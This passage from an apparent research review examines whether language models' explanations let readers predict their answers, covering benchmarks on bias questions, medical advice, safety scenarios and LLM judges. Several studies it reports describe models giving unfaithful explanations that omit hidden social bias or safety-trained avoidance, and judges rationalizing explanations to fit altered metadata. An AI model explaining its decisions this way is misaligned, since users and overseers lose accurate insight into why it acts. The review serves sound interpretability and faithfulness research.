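All three models almost always answered "undetermined". The two GPT models explained that the question was ambiguous. But when the question no longer mentioned wealth, both often chose the man who had asked for help, though his behaviour was just as ambiguous. Matton and colleagues suggest that safety training had taught the models to avoid choosing when a question mentions social identity. The explanations didn't mention this, so a reader would wrongly expect the models to still answer "undetermined" once wealth was removed.

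Swapping the men's wealth also changed GPT-3.5's answers. It was more than twice as likely to choose the man asking for help when he was the rich one, the opposite of the usual stereotype, and it didn't mention this bias in its explanations either. Across the 30 questions, hidden safety behaviour was more pronounced in GPT-4o, while hidden social bias was more common in GPT-3.5. A prompt encouraging the models to avoid stereotypes did not make their explanations more faithful, and sometimes made them less so.

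Omissions like these may help explain the low NSG that Mayne and colleagues found on the same benchmark, 9.4% for Qwen 3 32B and 2.9% for Gemma 3 27B. If these models usually decline to choose, as the three older ones did, predictors could guess most answers without an explanation. The remaining answers might depend on the identities that explanations leave out. Together, these effects would produce a low NSG, but nobody has checked whether they are the reason.

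In Matton and colleagues' study, all three models had higher faithfulness scores on the social questions (0.56 to 0.75) than on the medical ones (0.30 to 0.50), although the intervals are wide and overlap. Mayne and colleagues cite the study as also finding that models are less faithful on ethical issues, but these scores don't support that.

An explanation can also score high on faithfulness while omitting an important factor. On the bake-sale question, GPT-3.5 scored 0.72 because it always cited what the men were doing, which had the largest effect on its answer. It almost never cited their wealth, which had the second largest. Its explanation would be a good guide to how its answer changes with the men's behaviour, but a bad guide to how it changes with their wealth.

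### News summaries and medical advice

The tests described so far give the model only a few possible answers. When it writes freely, nobody can predict its exact words, so a correct prediction has to be defined differently. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* requires only that the explanation narrow down what the output will contain.

The method breaks an explanation into separate points. If a model says that its summary should include the key event, a reader will expect its summary of an article about the Olympic opening ceremony to mention the ceremony. An explanation applies to a new input only if all of its points have a match there. Precision is then:

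precision = points that appear in the new output ÷ all points in the explanation

Medical advice needs an extra step because the details that prompt the advice are separate from the advice itself. The researchers sorted the points in each explanation into patient details, such as persistent nasal discharge, and suggestions. They used the patient details to decide whether an explanation applied to a new patient, and the suggestions to score the reply. If an explanation contained three suggestions and the reply to a similar patient contained two of them, precision would be 67%.

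Student annotators scored GPT-4 Turbo's explanations on up to 45 new inputs for each task and type of explanation. GPT-4 Turbo was then the annotator in a larger test of three models. The table gives the average precision.

| Explained model | Annotator | News, chain-of-thought | News, post-hoc | Medical, chain-of-thought | Medical, post-hoc |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | People | 81% | 89% | 51% | 59% |
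| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | GPT-4 Turbo | 93% | 84% | 48% | 66% |
| GPT-4 | GPT-4 Turbo | 84% | 78% | 46% | 65% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-4 Turbo | 74% | 66% | 56% | 66% |

Precision was higher for news in every comparison except Llama's post-hoc explanations, which scored 66% on both tasks. The ranking of the models also depended on the task. Claude had a clear lead on news but none on medical advice.

Limpijankit and colleagues suggest that models explain themselves better on tasks that require a skill, such as summarizing, than on tasks that require knowledge, such as giving medical advice. Two tasks are weak evidence for this, especially since the prompts asked for different kinds of explanation. For news summaries, the models had to describe their approach in abstract terms and were warned of heavy penalties for revealing the topic. For medical advice, they had to identify the important details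 and recommend specific actions.

A reader hardly needs an explanation to predict that a news summary will mention the key event. A specific medical recommendation is harder to guess, so an explanation that lets readers predict half of the recommendations may help more than one that lets them predict 80% of a summary's general features. The study had no condition without explanations, so it can't show in which task explanations improved readers' predictions more.

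The method also worked less well for medical advice than for news. GPT-4 Turbo broke down 96% of the news explanations correctly but only 57% of the medical ones. In one error, it listed "possible heat-induced asthma" as a symptom when it was a suggested cause. Of the new articles it wrote, 74 of 76 matched every point of the explanation, compared with 52 of 90 new medical questions.

The researchers argue that the low medical scores still reflect the models' behaviour. When a model could see its original explanation while writing the new output, precision was 100%. The scoring can therefore detect an output that follows the explanation, but this result doesn't show that the new patient should have received the same advice.

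In their example, a model might tell someone who sometimes has chest pain during exercise to warm up properly and exercise less intensely. If the person adds that they recently started taking a supplement with a lot of caffeine, the model might sensibly tell them to stop taking it. The second question contains every detail of the first, so the original explanation appears to apply, but the extra detail changes the advice.

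### Scenarios related to AI safety

*ALMANACS* (Mills, Su and colleagues, 2023) tested explanations on 12 safety-related topics, including harmful requests, power-seeking and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The explanations were of two small open models, Flan-Alpaca (3 billion parameters) and Vicuna (7 billion).

The scenarios came from templates with five blanks, and each blank had 15 possible phrases. GPT-4 had to predict the probability that a model would answer yes to a new scenario, given ten similar scenarios from the same template and the model's probability of answering yes to each. In some conditions it also saw an explanation for each of the ten. The new scenarios contained some phrases that were not in the examples, so copying the probability from the closest example was less likely to work.

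The next table covers five topics and compares predictions made with and without the models' written explanations. The score is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the predicted probabilities are from the real ones. Lower scores are better, and zero is perfect.

| Topic | Flan-Alpaca, without | Flan-Alpaca, with | Vicuna, without | Vicuna, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
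| Goals of language models | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Hiring decisions | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.13 |
| Moral dilemmas | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| Situational awareness | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.27 |
| Average of all 12 topics | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.10 |

On average, the explanations made no difference for Flan-Alpaca and made predictions slightly worse for Vicuna. Nearly all of Vicuna's decline came from one topic, situational awareness. Without that topic, its average would be about 0.08 both with and without explanations. Lists of influential words and examples of similar scenarios with different answers didn't reliably help either.

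GPT-4 made better predictions when Mills and colleagues replaced the language model being predicted with a simple formula and gave GPT-4 accurate explanations of it. A vague description of the formula reduced GPT-4's error from 0.54 to 0.30, and the exact weights reduced it to 0.16. No type of explanation clearly helped the ten human predictors across the five topics they saw, though written explanations did help them on hiring decisions.

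The ten examples may have left little for explanations to add, whereas Mayne and colleagues' predictors saw only one previous answer. Mills and colleagues also selected the templates on which generalization was hardest. Since the two models are small and date from 2023, the results are poor evidence about current models.

The same topic can be harder to predict for one model than for another. Hiring decisions were the easiest topic to predict for Flan-Alpaca but among the hardest for Vicuna. A ranking of tasks based on one model may therefore not apply to another.

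### Choosing the reply that people prefer

Evidence on reward modelling is especially limited. It comes from a single study of models from 2023, in which Chen and colleagues found higher precision on their preference task than on StrategyQA but did not test a condition without explanations. No later study seems to have measured simulatability on reward modelling.

The closest later work is *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026), which examines language models that judge summaries. The researchers changed metadata labels and checked whether the judges' explanations changed to fit them. The explanations often did, though structured chain-of-thought prompting and another method reduced this rationalization. The results have no confidence intervals. The study gives a reason to distrust judges' explanations, but it did not ask anyone to predict a judge's next decision, so it does not estimate how useful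 the explanations are for prediction.

### Possible reasons for the differences

One possible reason is that some decisions involve more factors than others. Of the six tasks that use records, diabetes has the fewest features, with eight, and the highest NSG. Heart disease has the most features, with 13. But the dilemmas don't fit this pattern. In the example with the doctors and executives, most factors were equal on both sides, which left few for the model to explain. None of these studies tested whether explanations become more predictive when a task has fewer features. Matton and colleagues removed details from their questions, but only to measure how much each one affected the answers.

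How easily a model can describe the decisive factors may matter more than how many there are. Important features are hard to explain on some tasks but not on others. On the employee and income tasks, changes to the most influential features also tended to make explanations mislead every predictor. On the diabetes task, Mayne and colleagues found almost no such link. On the breast cancer task, the degree of malignancy influenced answers most but was no more likely than the average feature to be involved in a misleading explanation.

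Another possible explanation is that the models' choices are unstable. When two outcomes seem equally bad, a model may choose almost at random and then give a reason. In one dilemma, Claude Haiku 4.5 described the scenario as artificial and its own choice as arbitrary. Mayne and colleagues tested for instability by asking two models the same questions repeatedly, but they report the results for all tasks combined.

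Even so, the results give a rough upper limit on instability in the dilemmas. For Gemma 3 27B, a predictor that always gave the model's most common answer to each question would have been wrong only about 2.6% of the time. If all of those errors were on the dilemmas, which make up a seventh of the questions, the error rate there would be about 18%. For Qwen 3 32B, the same calculation gives 45%, which is close to random. Instability could therefore explain a low score on the dilemmas for Qwen but probably not for Gemma. It also can't explain Gemma's negative score, since explanations of purely random choices would neither help nor harm predictions.

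Explanations raised predictors' accuracy by 11.9 points when the model reported high confidence in its answer, 10.2 points at medium confidence and 4.5 points at low confidence. This is some indirect evidence that explanations help less when the options are nearly equal. But models reported low confidence in only about 2% of cases, and these may have come mostly from particular tasks.

Explanations may also state principles more broadly than the models apply them. This is the most natural reading of the example with the swerving car, and it could explain a negative NSG. A predictor given a principle against active harm would confidently apply it to every similar dilemma and guess wrong whenever the model makes an exception. Broad explanations aren't always misleading, though, since those of news summaries were broader than those of medical advice and had higher precision. Researchers could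 test for overly broad principles by collecting the ones a model states in dilemmas and counting how often it breaks each one.

Finally, results may differ between tasks because the experimenters built the counterfactuals differently. This is the best-tested possible cause, because Hong and Roth varied the follow-up questions while keeping the task, model and judge the same. GPT-3.5's chain-of-thought explanations raised the stronger judge's accuracy by 10.9 points when GPT-4 wrote the follow-ups and by 17.0 points on presupposition flips. The 17.0-point gain came entirely from the judge attempting more questions, since its accuracy on those it attempted fell slightly. After normalization, the gains are about 24% and 28%, so the type of follow-up question does affect the results, but the effect is much smaller than the gap between diabetes and the dilemmas.

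The dilemmas also differ from the records in other ways. Paired records differ in at most two features, but in paired dilemmas whole groups can trade places, which reverses who dies if the car continues. The dilemmas have no correct answers, so the experimenters couldn't balance the pairs by true outcome as they did for the records. The dilemmas also used a different prompt, which told the model to respond with one word only and then asked for a detailed assessment. A fairer comparison would use a consistent prompt and pairs of dilemmas that differ in only one or two people.

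## Why more accurate models need not be more predictable from their explanations

Higher accuracy, whether of a model or on a task, does not guarantee better explanations. Accuracy compares a model's answers with the correct ones, while simulatability compares them with the answers its explanation implies, so a model can do well on one measure and badly on the other.

### Four combinations

Suppose four models answer questions about which years from 2001 to 2040 are leap years. In that period, the leap years are the multiples of four. Each model states a rule in its explanations, but some follow a different rule when they answer.

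| Model | Leap years, according to its explanation | Years for which it answers yes | Task accuracy | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Multiples of four | Multiples of four | 100% | 100% |
| B | Even years | Even years | 75% | 100% |
| C | Even years | Multiples of four | 100% | 75% |
| D | Multiples of four | Even years | 75% | 75% |

Model A is both correct and predictable. Model B states a false rule and always follows it, so it wrongly calls 2022 a leap year, as a reader of its explanation would expect. Model C gives correct answers for a reason it doesn't state. Its explanation will lead a reader to expect a yes for 2022, but it will correctly say no. Model D states the true rule but doesn't follow it, so a reader will expect the right answer for 2022 and get the wrong one.

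The most useful explanation here comes from B, which is often wrong. Suppose a predictor knows the calendar and, when it has no explanation, assumes that every model will answer correctly. It then predicts A and C perfectly and is right about B and D 75% of the time. Reading the explanations raises its accuracy to 100% on B, lowers it to 75% on C, and does not change it on A and D. Explanations cannot improve predictions of a model that is always right if the predictor always knows the right answer.

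Real models' mistakes can be as regular as model B's. In one case from Karvonen and colleagues, Gemma 3 27B recommended MiniLM for building a chatbot, although MiniLM can't generate text. When the prompt added that the chatbot must answer users in natural language, Gemma still recommended a model of the same kind.

Accuracy does put some limits on precision. On a yes/no question, the model's answer matches its explanation if both are right or both are wrong. Let a be the share of predictable counterfactuals that the model answers correctly, and t the share for which its explanation implies the correct answer. Then:

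|a + t − 1| ≤ precision ≤ 1 − |a − t|

If explanations always imply the correct answer, t is 100% and precision equals accuracy, so a more accurate model is more predictable. But if a and t are both 80%, precision can be anywhere from 60% to 100%, depending on how often the model and its explanations are wrong about the same questions.

### Lower accuracy with higher precision

Chen and colleagues found that accuracy was higher on StrategyQA than on their preference task, but precision was lower. Averaged over both models and both kinds of explanation, accuracy was 75.9% on StrategyQA and 66.7% on the preference task, while precision was 79.8% and 89.0%. They suggest that precision depends more on how complex the model's decision process is than on how often the model is right.

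On the preference task, a model is correct if it picks the reply that people preferred. A model that always picked the more detailed reply, and said so in its explanations, would be easy to predict but wrong whenever people preferred the shorter one. If the models were as accurate on the follow-up questions as on the original ones, a precision of 89% means that explanations correctly predicted a wrong answer in at least 22% of the predictable cases. The assumption of equal accuracy is hard to check because the follow-ups have no human preference labels.

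The comparison between the tasks is loose because they used different predictors and different follow-up questions. The results are good evidence that accuracy doesn't determine precision, but they don't show that harder tasks lead to better explanations.

### Accuracy and NSG across 18 models

Mayne and colleagues gave all their models the same questions and predictors, so their results allow a fairer comparison. Gemma 3 4B has the highest NSG of the 18 models, at 36.5%, but it answered only 52.6% of questions correctly on the six tasks with known answers. Gemini 3 Pro answered 67.2% correctly but has a lower NSG, at 28.4%.

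Accuracy and NSG also diverge within model families. Qwen 3 32B is less accurate than Qwen 3 8B (55.1% versus 62.3%) but has a higher NSG (36% versus 29%). Claude Sonnet 4.5 is about ten points less accurate than Haiku and Opus, but its explanations have the highest NSG of the three.

Some models with helpful explanations did worse than chance on particular tasks. Qwen 3 32B was right only 34.2% of the time when predicting whether an employee would leave, and only 31.8% of the time when predicting whether breast cancer would return. Scores this far below 50% can't come from random guessing, so the model must have been making the same kind of mistake repeatedly, and a good explanation could let a reader predict that mistake.

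Mayne and colleagues don't report how accuracy relates to NSG across models, so the correlations below are new calculations from their published figures. For models they tested at several levels of reasoning effort, the calculations use the results at medium effort. The three weakest models are Qwen 3 0.6B, Qwen 3 1.7B and Gemma 3 1B.

| Correlation of task accuracy with: | All 18 models | Without the three weakest |
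|---|---|---|
| Predictors' accuracy without explanations | +0.82 | +0.57 |
| Predictors' accuracy with explanations | +0.67 | +0.06 |
| NSG | +0.44 | −0.48 |

Across all 18 models, more accurate models tend to have a higher NSG, but this trend depends entirely on the three weakest. Among the other 15, more accurate models tend to have a lower NSG.

Neither correlation with NSG is statistically significant at the 5% level, and models from the same family aren't independent. The accuracy figures also leave out the self-driving-car dilemmas, which have no correct answers but count towards NSG. The result changes a lot depending on which models are left out. Dropping Qwen 3 4B as well, which has the next-lowest NSG, would change the correlation from −0.48 to −0.67. These figures give no reason to think that greater accuracy makes a capable model's explanations more helpful, but they are too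 weak to show that it makes them less helpful.

The first two rows suggest why the correlation with NSG might be negative. Among the 15 stronger models, the more accurate ones were easier to predict without explanations but no easier with them, so their explanations improved the predictions less. The same happens in the leap-year example, where the predictor can foresee model A's correct answers without an explanation.

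### Reasoning that starts from a planted error

In *RFEval*, Han, Lee and Do (2026) also found little connection between accuracy and faithfulness, using a test that doesn't involve a predictor. They gave 12 open reasoning models 7,186 problems in areas such as maths, code and law. Each model answered normally, then answered again, continuing from planted reasoning that contained a subtle error and argued for a wrong answer.

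A model passed only if the planted text changed the conclusion of its reasoning or its final answer. Its reasoning, explanation and answer also had to support the same conclusion within each of the two runs, unless the model openly identified what was wrong with the earlier reasoning.

The models passed in about half of all cases. A model could pass with a wrong answer if it openly followed the planted error to its conclusion, and fail with a right one if, for example, it continued the flawed argument and then gave the correct answer without acknowledging the change. After controlling for differences between models and between tasks, Han and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.09 between accuracy and faithfulness. The 95% confidence interval runs from −0.14 to 0.31, so a modest link is possible.

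An odd feature of the test may weaken the link. Under its formula, a model fails if it points out the planted error and returns to its original conclusion, because the planted text hasn't changed that conclusion. Many people would consider this ideal behaviour, and it would also make the model more accurate.

Passing the test is also different from being predictable. Olmo 3 7B passed 61% of the time after supervised fine-tuning and 51% after further reinforcement learning, but Mayne and colleagues found that NSG rose during post-training in the same model family.

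### Confident answers

The models in Mayne and colleagues' study also rated their confidence in each answer as high, medium or low. High-confidence answers were correct 57.3% of the time, medium-confidence answers 58.1% and low-confidence answers 67.8%. NSG instead fell as confidence fell, from about 37% at high confidence to 32% at medium and 11% at low. Higher stated confidence therefore went with more useful explanations, but not with more accurate answers.

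For all eight proprietary models, explanations helped predictors more when the model's confidence was high than when it was medium. Claude Opus 4.5's explanations raised predictors' accuracy by 16.8 points at high confidence and 8.9 points at medium confidence. For Gemini 3 Pro, the gains were 13.3 and 4.7 points. Mayne and colleagues describe the open-weight models as mixed, but the three larger Gemma 3 models show the same pattern as the proprietary ones. The exceptions are Gemma 3 1B and the Qwen 3 models from 4B to 32B, whose explanations helped more at medium confidence.

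A likely reason is that models are confident when most of the evidence points the same way. If a patient has five signs of heart disease, changing one of them probably won't alter the model's answer, and an explanation that lists all five makes this clear, even if the diagnosis is wrong. Alternatively, models may be more confident on tasks where explanations help more. Comparing confidence levels within each task would distinguish these possibilities.

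### Explanations written by more accurate models

When Mayne and colleagues swapped explanations between model families, a model's answers were slightly easier to predict from its own explanations than from those of other models, even stronger ones. For example, GPT-5.2 is about 12 points more accurate than Claude Sonnet 4.5, but predictors did better on Claude's answers with Claude's own explanations than with GPT-5.2's. If accuracy made explanations more predictive, GPT-5.2's explanations should have helped more.

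One of their examples shows how this can happen. Both models predicted that a woman in an entry-level sales job would soon leave her company. In GPT-5.2's explanation, the strongest reason was that she had been there for less than two years. Claude's explanation emphasised her low salary and junior position, given her age and bachelor's degree. In the counterfactual, the employee had a postgraduate degree and had been at the company for three to five years. GPT-5.2 predicted that she would stay, while Claude still predicted that she would leave.

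All five predictors got both answers right when they read each model's own explanation, and both wrong when they read the other model's. Both explanations give sensible reasons why someone might leave a job, and GPT-5.2 was much more accurate on this task (60.0%, compared with 36.8% for Claude). But GPT-5.2's explanation was about length of service, which evidently had less effect on Claude's answers.

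Mayne and colleagues chose this example to illustrate the effect, and the average difference is much smaller. The advantage was also larger for models with a higher NSG (rank correlation 0.66), so the models whose explanations help most also tend to be those whose explanations are hardest to replace.

Information from inside a model doesn't necessarily help a predictor either. Karvonen and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.8 three tools that describe a model's internal activity in words, and asked it to judge whether edits to a prompt would change Gemma 3 27B's behaviour. Its AUROC was 0.814 without the tools and between 0.808 and 0.812 with them. The AUROC of another predictor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, fell from 0.793 to 0.654 with one of the tools.

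The tools' descriptions usually included both the edited detail and the behaviour, but hardly ever a statement that one caused the other. For one tool, Karvonen and colleagues checked 479 cases in which the edit changed the behaviour, and found an explicit statement of the cause in only three. A predictor needs to know how a detail affects the answer, but an explanation may omit this even if its author is capable or has access to the model's internals.

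### The limit set by random variation

Equally accurate models can also differ in how consistently they answer. Suppose two models each answer 90% of yes/no questions correctly. One always gets the same 90% right and the rest wrong, so a reader could in principle predict every answer. The other has a 90% chance of being right each time it answers, whatever the question, so no reader can predict more than 90% of its answers on average.

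Random variation therefore limits NSG as well. If m is the average probability that a model gives its most common answer to a question, and b is the predictors' accuracy without explanations, then:

highest possible NSG = (m − b) ÷ (1 − b)

Mayne and colleagues' limits of 77.8% for Qwen 3 32B and 91.0% for Gemma 3 27B imply that m is about 94% and 97%.

Qwen and Gemma have nearly equal measured NSG scores, but Qwen's is 46% of the highest possible score and Gemma's is 38%, because the highest possible score is lower for Qwen. With explanations, predictors were wrong about 19% of the time for both models. A perfect predictor would have made about a third as many mistakes on Qwen's answers, but only about a seventh as many on Gemma's.

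Very high accuracy does limit random variation. On a question with two options, a model gives its most common answer at least as often as it gives the correct one, so m can't be lower than accuracy. If a model is right 95% of the time, a perfect reader would be wrong in at most 5% of predictions. But the models in this study were right between 39% and 67% of the time, so their accuracy guarantees very little consistency.

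Random variation can also make an explanation misleading. A model may give an answer that it would rarely repeat, then explain it as if the answer were settled. Mayne and colleagues argue that a perfectly faithful model would express its uncertainty, but report never seeing this. GPT-5.2 came close in the dilemma where it called its choice arbitrary, but their scoring could not reward this because each predictor had to give a single answer. Karvonen and colleagues avoided much of the problem by filtering out unstable behaviour, such as a story's main character changing from "Sarah" to "Anna" after a trivial edit to the prompt.

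### Where ability does help

Very weak models explain themselves poorly. The three weakest models have NSGs of 11% to 18%, while every other model scores at least 24%. Low accuracy on these tasks can't be the whole reason, because Qwen 3 1.7B and Gemma 3 27B were almost equally accurate (49.8% and 49.5%) but had NSGs of 16% and 35%.

More basic abilities probably matter here. To give a useful explanation, a model has to follow the instructions, base its answer on the details of the case, and identify which of them mattered. About a quarter of Gemma 3 1B's cases are missing from the results on confidence, compared with almost none of Gemma 3 27B's, probably because the smaller model often failed to reply in the required format. Qwen 3 0.6B evidently made little use of the details, since it gave nearly the same answer in every case.

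A model also has to give similar weight to the same details in the next case. None of this requires it to know which symptoms really indicate heart disease. Once a model has these abilities, more medical knowledge could correct its diagnoses without making its explanations better at predicting them. Conversely, when Hase and Potts trained models on questions with planted cues, the models' reasoning became far more predictive while their accuracy barely changed.
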